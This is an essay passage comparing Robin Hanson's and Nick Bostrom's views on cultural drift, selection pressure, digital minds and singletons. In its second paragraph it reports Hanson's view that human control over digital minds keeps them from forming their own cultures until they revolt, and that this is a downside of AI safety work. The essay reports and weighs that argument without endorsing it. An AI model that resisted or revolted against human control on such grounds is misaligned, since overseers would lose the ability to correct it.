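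Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. He argues in his post on Overcoming Bias that selection on human culture has become too weak. Compared with a few centuries ago, norms within each culture change faster, and cultures face less selection pressure and vary less from one another. In terms of the Price equation, the transmission term has grown while the selection term has shrunk. Hanson thinks cultures are therefore probably drifting away from norms that help them survive. He sees falling fertility as one result, and expects a shrinking population to halt innovation after the equivalent of a little over half a century of progress at past rates.

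Hanson thinks digital minds could help restore selection among cultures, because subsistence wages would again expose badly adapted cultures to poverty and war. He is less sure that there would be enough cultural variety for selection to act on. Cheap travel and communication push toward a single world culture, but different groups might handle the arrival of digital minds differently. He also thinks human control could be an obstacle. If people in effect enslave digital minds, those minds may be unable to form cultures with their own values, and cultural drift would continue until they revolted. He considers this a neglected downside of work on AI safety.

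Bostrom and Hanson disagree partly because they are worried about different dangers. Bostrom fears a civilization that survives without the things that make survival worthwhile, while Hanson fears one that cannot sustain itself. A culture can be good at surviving and still contain little that people value, so Hanson could be right about drift without refuting Bostrom.

To make his case, Hanson would have to show that low fertility results from harmful drift rather than from choices people would still make after careful thought. He would also have to show that selection among digital minds would act on whole cultures, since selection among individual minds can favor those that exploit their neighbors. Most importantly, he would need evidence that poverty and war would leave cultures with values worth having.

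Bostrom would have to show that competition is likely to eliminate art, play or consciousness, a question he leaves open. He would also have to explain how a singleton would avoid the drift that worries Hanson. A singleton has no rivals whose success could expose its mistakes, so nothing outside it would correct its values if they drifted. Exact copying could keep its values fixed, but that would also make its founders' mistakes permanent. Bostrom and Shulman recognize part of this problem and advise against making many permanent choices early, especially any that might remove the will to reverse them.

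Hanson would let digital minds' values change about as much as human values would have changed without digital minds, even if the change came much sooner. Suppose culture changes by a fixed amount each time the economy doubles, and the doubling time falls from 20 years to three months. Five centuries of cultural change would then take just over six years. Someone could accept all of Hanson's claims about drift and still want to slow the change.
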